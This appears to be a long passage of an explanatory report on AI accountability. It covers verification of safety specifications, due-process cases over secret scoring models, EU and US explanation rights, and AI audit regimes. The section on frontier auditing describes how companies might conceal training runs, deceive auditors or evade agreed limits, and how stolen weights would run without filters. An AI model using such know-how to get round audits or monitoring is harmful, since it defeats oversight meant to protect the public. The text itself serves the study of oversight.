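Supporters reply that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. A power grid operator could require the voltage and frequency to stay within certain limits, and engineers already know how to write such rules. A specification can also be deliberately cautious and forbid some harmless actions. This is a good answer for systems with one job, but it is less convincing for a general assistant, because rules strict enough to prevent every serious harm might also prevent most useful work.

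AI help with the specifications would not remove the problem either. The best method that Amster and colleagues tested still missed some faulty specifications, even though the requirements were much simpler than a definition of harm.

The other main objection is that the world model will be wrong. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can describe things like human biology accurately enough for a proof about the symbols to guarantee what happens in the world. A system that designs medicines would need such a description, and one that has to resist manipulation by people would need a model of how people behave.

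Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. The aircraft problem does this on a small scale by allowing for several responses from the pilot, and another problem in the same competition adds a small unknown error to a vehicle's acceleration. A proof that covers the whole range of possibilities holds for any true value within it. But someone has to choose the range. A range that is too narrow leaves out real events such as the wet road, and if it is very wide, the verifier may be unable to prove any action safe.

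They also suggest comparing the model's predictions with what happens while the system runs, and switching to a simpler, safer mode when the two differ. A car on a wet road might detect that it is slowing less than predicted and leave a larger gap to the car ahead. This works if there is time to react and a safe state to return to. An agent that sends messages or makes payments is harder to make safe this way, because stopping it doesn't undo what it has already done.

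## Who must answer when a model decides about a person, and what explanation is owed?

Most models that decide about people have no mathematical guarantee, and some of their decisions will be wrong. The institution using the model usually has to answer for those mistakes, but only if somebody has the power to force it to. Several laws now require institutions to explain automated decisions. An explanation can help people find mistakes in the data held about them, but they can rarely tell whether it describes the model accurately.

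### An actor, a forum and consequences

Researchers often use a definition of accountability that the political scientist Mark Bovens wrote with European Union institutions in mind. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an organisation, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can then ask questions and finally pass judgement.

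The actor must also face possible consequences. Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences don't have to be formal punishments. Many ombudsmen, for example, can't impose a fine but still get people redress.

Under this definition, a lender that sends a refusal letter has completed only the first stage. If the applicant phones and the staff can't answer questions about the decision, the second stage fails. Consulting campaigners before launching a model doesn't yet make a company accountable to them, because accountability in this sense concerns what the actor has already done.

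### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later applied them to machine learning.

The first barrier is the problem of many hands. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses reliable borrowers from one region. One team defined what the model should predict, another chose the data, and a third trained many versions and picked the one with the best average accuracy. The teams may also have started from a technology company's general-purpose model. Any of these choices could have caused the mistakes. Cooper and colleagues think people can trace such harms, and they recommend audits at every stage of development instead of only at the end.

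The second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, and so as nobody's fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because even a good model makes mistakes. If a company says its skin cancer detector is 94% accurate, it can dismiss any missed tumour as one of the expected errors. If accuracy later falls well below 94%, it can blame a bug, even if the cause was negligence.

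The third barrier is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compares it to blaming the bullet for a shooting. A mathematical guarantee can encourage this, because a company can present the guaranteed error rate as a fact about the machine, even though people decided the rate was good enough. Cooper and colleagues also object to the phrase "accountable algorithms", the title of a paper by Kroll and colleagues, because only people and organisations can answer for harm.

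The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products while disclaiming responsibility in their terms of service. Some use trade secrecy to keep auditors out. Others blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, judged many teachers partly by a secret statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average. SAS divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and the district used this score to give each teacher one of five ratings. A teacher with a score of −2.01 got the lowest rating and one with −1.99 got the next lowest, though the difference between the two scores was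 meaningless.

In 2012 the school district made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The school district also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In each of the next few years, it got rid of between 20% and 25% of those teachers.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. SAS had refused to show its program to either the district or the teachers, and the district neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. The teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher would get, but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

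The district admitted that mistakes could happen, but it wouldn't correct them promptly. Each score depended on other teachers' data, so correcting one meant paying SAS to analyse the whole district again, which might change everyone else's score. To verify one score, a teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all of them.

Under the US Constitution, a state can't deprive people of property without due process of law, and courts treat a teacher's job under contract as property. Before dismissing a teacher, a public school must give its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. They had learned about the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but an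 appeals court ruled that this wasn't enough. Smith held that teachers, too, must have a chance to test the results used against them.

The district objected that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but pointed out that the district had chosen to rely on a secret method. If that method made due process impossible, the court could strike down the district's policy without exposing the secrets.

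Under this ruling, the teachers could insist on checking the calculation of their scores, but not on a better measure. Smith used "accurate" to mean that SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method, with the right data and working software. The teachers also argued that the scores were a bad measure of teaching, and lost. Smith wrote that governments may use "blunt tools". A public body needs only a rational basis for such a policy, and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

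SAS might have met part of this demand with a zero-knowledge proof that it had used the same secret program for every teacher, but the proof wouldn't have revealed a wrong test score from another school.

The ruling allowed the due process claim to go to trial, but the two sides settled first, in October 2017. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop dismissing teachers over "unverifiable" scores. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the teachers' union, in AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the ban applies as long as teachers can't independently test or challenge their scores. Because of the settlement, no court decided how much access would have been enough.

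Wisconsin's supreme court had ruled differently a year earlier, letting judges consider COMPAS scores although the formula was secret. Smith noted that the score there was not the deciding factor. Houston made a similar argument, but Smith concluded from its targets and contract rules that no hearing officer could freely ignore a low score.

### Does EU law include a right to an explanation?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, contains three passages that matter here:

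- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.
- Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.
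- Recital 71 mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached". But it belongs to the preamble, which isn't binding.

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued that the law would effectively create a right to an explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. People could then find out, for example, whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely.

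Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general, which a lender can give before it decides anything, from the reasons for one decision. They argued that the binding articles required only the general explanation, and called this a "right to be informed". An earlier draft had included a right to reasons for a specific decision, and they thought legislators had left it out on purpose. They also pointed out that either right would cover only a narrow range of decisions, because of the word "solely".

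In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles assessed information by what it lets a person do. For example, it should let someone who isn't a technical expert understand a decision well enough to decide whether to sue for discrimination. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 therefore create a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. They added that if a model can't provide what the law requires, nobody can lawfully use it for these decisions.

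Wachter and colleagues accepted that the distinction between the general system and the particular decision matters little for a simple, fully disclosed model such as the three-weight formula. If the model combined thousands of decision trees, an applicant would learn almost nothing from a general description about why the lender refused them.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's highest court answered much of this question in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet the customer's credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information. The court responsible for enforcing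 that decision then asked the EU court what information Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

The ruling treats an explanation as a right, because people need one to contest a decision. This is close to Selbst and Powles's position. The press release, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sets out the main requirements:

- The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
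- Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible.
- It may be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.
- A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

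The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible account of how credit scoring usually works wouldn't satisfy them.

An earlier ruling, from 2023, addresses one version of the problem of many hands by making it harder for a scoring company to say that somebody else made the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when choosing its customers.

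Arthur Cox advises companies to prepare simple explanations, partly in the hope that they won't have to disclose technical details. This is sensible for a company, but an authority may then never see the model behind the explanation unless the customer complains.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law has long required lenders to explain why they refuse credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, the lender must give applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

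The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), told lenders in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty to give reasons still applied even if their algorithms were too complicated for them to identify those reasons. But the bureau withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The law firm WBK reports in *Federal Regulatory Developments* that the bureau withdrew several items on refusal notices for credit decisions that use AI or complex models.

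The legal duty didn't change, because it comes from the statute and the regulation. A lender whose model has thousands of decision trees must still name its principal reasons, but it can no longer rely on the bureau's guidance about how the duty applies to such models. Different methods for choosing the reasons, such as the one from Wells Fargo, can rank the factors differently.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

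Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, hiring and deciding who gets public benefits.

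Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers cases that the GDPR may miss, because it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. If a caseworker refuses a benefit after reading a model's recommendation, the decision might fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR but within Article 86. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation, though it may have bought the system from another company and know little about how it works. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

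It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the EU postponed by an amendment in July 2026, so on a literal reading it may already apply. But it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which now apply to these uses only from 2 December 2027. People probably can't count on using the right before then.

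### Could a person detect a false explanation?

Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that its model used their income and two missed payments, and that it would have approved them with only one missed payment. The applicant can check whether they missed two. If one is a mistake, they have good grounds to complain.

But the applicant can't check whether the model would have approved them with one missed payment, because they can't submit an application with a different history. The lender might also have left out a third factor, such as their postcode. Even an honest lender can mislead them, since two runs of SHAP on the same decision may give different main reasons, and the applicant sees only one list.

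People can detect a false explanation more easily if they compare their letters. If the lender approved another applicant with the same income and the same two missed payments, something not mentioned in the letter must have made the difference, such as another input or a change to the model. A single applicant is unlikely to find such a match, but a consumer group with thousands of letters might.

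Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale therefore doubt that individual rights are enough. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people get the illusion of a remedy but little real help. They would keep those rights, but want more use of impact assessments, judicial review, and agencies that act on users' behalf.

Nicholas Diakopoulos suggested a more direct test for public bodies in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2016). Under a new law, members of the public could submit test data, and the government would have to run its algorithm on the data and publish the results. Someone could submit two benefit claims that differ only in the claimant's race, or only in the detail cited in a refusal letter as the reason. The government could keep its code secret, but the public would still need evidence that it had run the same algorithm it uses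 for real claims.

A court or authority that receives a company's model after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could run similar tests in private. It could enter the customer's data, change the items named in the explanation and see whether the result changes. However, the ruling requires the company to hand over the model so that the court or authority can decide what to disclose. Testing whether the explanation is true is a separate task that needs technical staff and a working copy of the system.

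### What it takes to change the decision

Even someone with an accurate explanation may be unable to change the outcome. A Houston teacher who found a mistake could not have had it corrected promptly. The teacher, like Glenn Rodríguez with his COMPAS form, needed someone to correct the data, rerun the calculation and reconsider the decision before it did more harm.

The reviewer has to be able to overrule the model. Selbst and Powles cite draft guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, which required oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who can only read out the model's reasons doesn't meet that standard. A review also doesn't help much if the reviewer just runs the same model on the same data.

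People also need legal grounds to object to the rule itself. A reviewer who checks only whether the lender applied its rule correctly would uphold even a refusal based on an applicant's typing in capital letters. In Houston, the court considered whether the scores measured good teaching, but the legal standard was so lenient that the teachers lost.

For some harms, the law could compensate victims without requiring them to understand the model. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, under which a company must pay for certain harms even if nobody proves it was at fault. This would help with the problem of many hands, because victims wouldn't have to show which team or supplier made the mistake. It would also give the companies best placed to prevent harm a reason to take more care.

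Strict liability is easier to apply to a radiation overdose than to a refused loan. The patient has a visible injury, but a refused borrower may have to show that the refusal was a mistake, and nobody can observe whether they would have repaid a loan they never received.

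## Who certifies models, and what does a certificate show?

People who can't test a model themselves can rely on someone who has, if they have good reason to trust the examiner. A certificate is worth little if the examiner saw only what the company chose to show, or if the standard left out what people care about. The AI audits that laws have required so far often have one of these faults.

### Internal audits, paid audits and certificates

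In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine its system. In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, published an influential procedure for such audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The auditors first establish what the product is for and whom it could harm, then map who builds it and whom it affects. They collect documents such as datasheets and model cards, and test the system. Finally, they weigh the risks and work out with the product team what to fix.

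Internal auditors may have access to everything, and they can report problems before anyone uses the product. But they work for the company they are examining, and the public rarely sees their reports.

A company can instead pay outsiders for an audit, as Pymetrics did for its hiring software. The contract determines what the auditors may examine and what they may publish.

Certification gives the examiner some authority over the company. A regulator, or an organisation it has approved, checks the system against an official standard and can refuse or withdraw the certificate. If the company needs the certificate to sell its product, it can't ignore a bad result.

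### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine the companies that build the most capable models. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe.

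| Level | Access | What auditors take for granted | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, plus some internal documents | The company's statements are true | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months with partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this model |
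| AAL-3, high | Several years of white-box access to all models, with training data, computing records and any staff or documents the auditors ask for | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs, inspections of chips and unannounced visits | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed limits on training, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

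An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but it would miss a system the company hadn't mentioned. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't call such a brief check an audit. At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they check that the model they tested is the one in use. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a long-running cover-up.

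An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment, but it isn't reliable enough when the stakes are very high and the company is expected to exploit every opportunity to cheat. AAL-4 is for such cases, for example if the United States and China wanted to verify each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can still give a misleading picture of the company. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Or the chatbot may have excellent filters while the company stores the model's weights on poorly protected servers, where a thief could copy them and run the model without the filters.

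Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier models, meaning those no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for the largest AI companies, so price is unlikely to be their main reason for refusing an audit.

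### Why nobody can yet do the most thorough audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to be possible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Some of the obstacles are technical. To rule out a secret training run, an AAL-3 auditor has to account for the company's use of computing power, which is hard to do reliably. The auditor would also want cryptographic proof of how the company trained its models, but such proofs are still very slow for large models. Another problem is how to test a model without revealing its weights to the auditor or the auditor's questions to the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this on secure chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

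AAL-4 requires evidence from the hardware. Auditors would need formally verified logging software and would take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues consider this infeasible today.

An AAL-3 audit also faces organisational obstacles, because it needs several accredited auditors who are willing to stay for years, a body that inspects their work, and money that doesn't come from the company. Brundage and colleagues were still calling for someone to set up an accreditation programme.

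### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still worry about losing the next contract after a critical report. A company that can choose its auditor can also look for a lenient one. Secret terms make this easier, and Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies mostly negotiate each assessment separately and confidentially. Sometimes nobody even discloses who the evaluators were.

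Several safeguards proposed for AI auditing come from other industries. Lead auditors would not be allowed to own shares in the company they audit, and people who move between a company and its auditor would have to wait before working on its audits. Auditing firms would also have to avoid depending on any one client. In other industries, the usual warning threshold is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client. This would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because a specialist firm with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

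Paying certifiers differently could remove more of the conflict of interest. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then cut pollution.

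The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. A measurement of smoke is also easier to repeat than an assessment of a company's safety culture. Still, a central fund for AI audits wouldn't need new technology. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternatives of this kind by the end of 2026. Several of them work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger market for audits.

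### What New York's hiring law produced

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision software. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates that they use it.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, and for combinations of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool unless someone takes action under another law.

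In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked what employers had posted in the law's first months. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and 23 of the 26 that replied to the researchers said it didn't. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that is exempt.

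Some employers also had a good reason to keep an audit secret. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market have impact ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were that low.

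Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. By then the published results were less favorable, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Missing information was the larger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some candidates.

Suppose the tool that selected 45 of 100 women also assessed 50 people who didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.6. When Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They don't think that all the candidates with missing data belong to one group. But even when they assumed that these candidates resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

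Some audits would have shown little even with complete data. The law lets auditors use test data if an employer has too few real candidates, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Employers can also share an audit based on pooled data, which may include few or none of their own candidates. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If half the women and half the men scored above the median, an employer could report a perfect ratio even if it interviewed only the top 5%, almost all of them men.

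*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how auditors access the tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

The city did little to enforce the law. New York's state comptroller reviewed enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department also reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

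The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a team for data-driven investigations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

### When EU providers may assess themselves

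Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, which include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, the provider carries out this assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documents, and confirms that it developed the system as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. No outsider has to examine the model first, though regulators can investigate later and fine a provider that broke the rules.

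The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for these assessments. It examines the documents, can ask for the training data and further tests, and issues a certificate that lasts up to four years. AI systems in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, go through the procedure for that product, which may also involve a notified body.

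A CE mark on a hiring tool will usually mean that the provider has declared that it meets the legal requirements, not that anyone else has checked. The provider takes legal responsibility for this declaration, which makes it more than a marketing claim, but the process still amounts to an internal audit.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Without those standards, providers would have had to decide for themselves what general requirements, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", meant.

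### A certificate for a model that changes

A certificate describes the version of a model that an assessor examined, but developers often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale. Requiring a new assessment for every update might lead them to leave known faults in place to avoid the delay. If updates never required one, the certificate would soon describe a version no longer in use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals with this through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave it explicit power to approve them in 2022, and it published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. When a company applies to sell a device, it can include a plan with three parts:

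- A description of the specific changes it intends to make.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the new data, the retraining, the tests and the results that a new version must achieve, and how the company will release the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans from one brand of scanner. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model for two other brands. The protocol could require the company to collect 1,000 new scans from at least five hospitals. It could also require the new version to detect at least 92% of strokes without raising more false alarms than the old one. The company would also have to check that the update didn't make the model worse for particular groups, such as older patients.

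The plan lets the company release the new version without a new application, but only if that version passes. If the company later wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to apply again, because that would change what the device is for.

The FDA's authorisation therefore covers the first version and an agreed way of replacing it. This is a sensible compromise, but it relies on the company to run the later tests honestly, since the FDA doesn't review each result before release. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A significant change normally requires a new conformity assessment, but a system that keeps learning doesn't need one for changes that its provider planned and documented in the original assessment.

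The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model than to the stroke software, which does one task and whose missed strokes doctors can count. A language model has many uses, and its developer can change how it behaves without retraining it. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to state which model, settings and safeguards they cover, and to lapse automatically after a material change. They admit that nobody agrees yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

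### What frontier companies must do in the United States

No regulator in the United States has to certify a frontier model before its release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

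New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither law requires an outside audit, so a developer in California could comply by truthfully reporting that no outsiders took part in its assessments.

The first broad commitment to hire auditors came in September 2026, when six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord is "morally binding" but has no legal force. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's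 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

On 3 December the companies agreed on a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to "monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by that date.

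The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards for those controls exist. The milestones that Reuters reported don't specify how much the auditors will see, whether they will publish their findings or what happens if the findings are bad. They could do an AAL-1 audit with a few weeks of queries and some internal documents. To go further, they would need the kind of access to weights, data and staff that Casper and colleagues argued for. The commitment still goes beyond what either state law requires, and it should create some demand for auditors.

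### Box-ticking and false comfort

Critics of mandatory audits worry that companies will do the minimum and carry on as before. The word "audited" might then make people trust a system more than they should, which could be worse than having no audit.

In New York, according to Gerchick and colleagues, one auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of candidates. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, which would have misled any job seeker who believed it.

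One reply is that New York's law is badly written and a better one would produce better audits. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to send every audit to a public archive, so that nobody could quietly replace an unfavourable one. They also want a standard audit format that includes the tool's version, and tests for more kinds of discrimination than the law covers. These changes would make poor audits easier to spot, but employers could still decide that the law doesn't apply to them, so a better law would also need to define more clearly which tools it covers.

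Brundage and colleagues also worry about box-ticking and want auditors to have more freedom to choose their own tests, keep those tests secret from the company and follow up unexpected problems. Auditors would count it against a company if it refused access without a good reason. A separate body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be patterned on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere.

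A leading accounting firm approved Enron's accounts for years, so audits can fail even in a field with detailed standards, qualified professionals and penalties for fraud. AI auditing has much less of all three. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to think that paying auditors independently and repeating some of their checks would help, but nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI companies.

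Supporters also point out that without audits, the public often has only the company's own claims. Even an AAL-1 audit gives more evidence than that, as long as the report states the audit's limits clearly. For example, writing "We found no evidence of this ability in three weeks of queries" is much less likely to mislead people than writing "passed".

However, New York's employers had reason to fear that a bad result, honestly reported, would be used against them in court. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered employers protection from liability for audits they publish under a local law. Such protection would probably lead employers to publish more bad results. But if it were too broad, candidates rejected by a biased tool might learn about the bias and be unable to sue over it.
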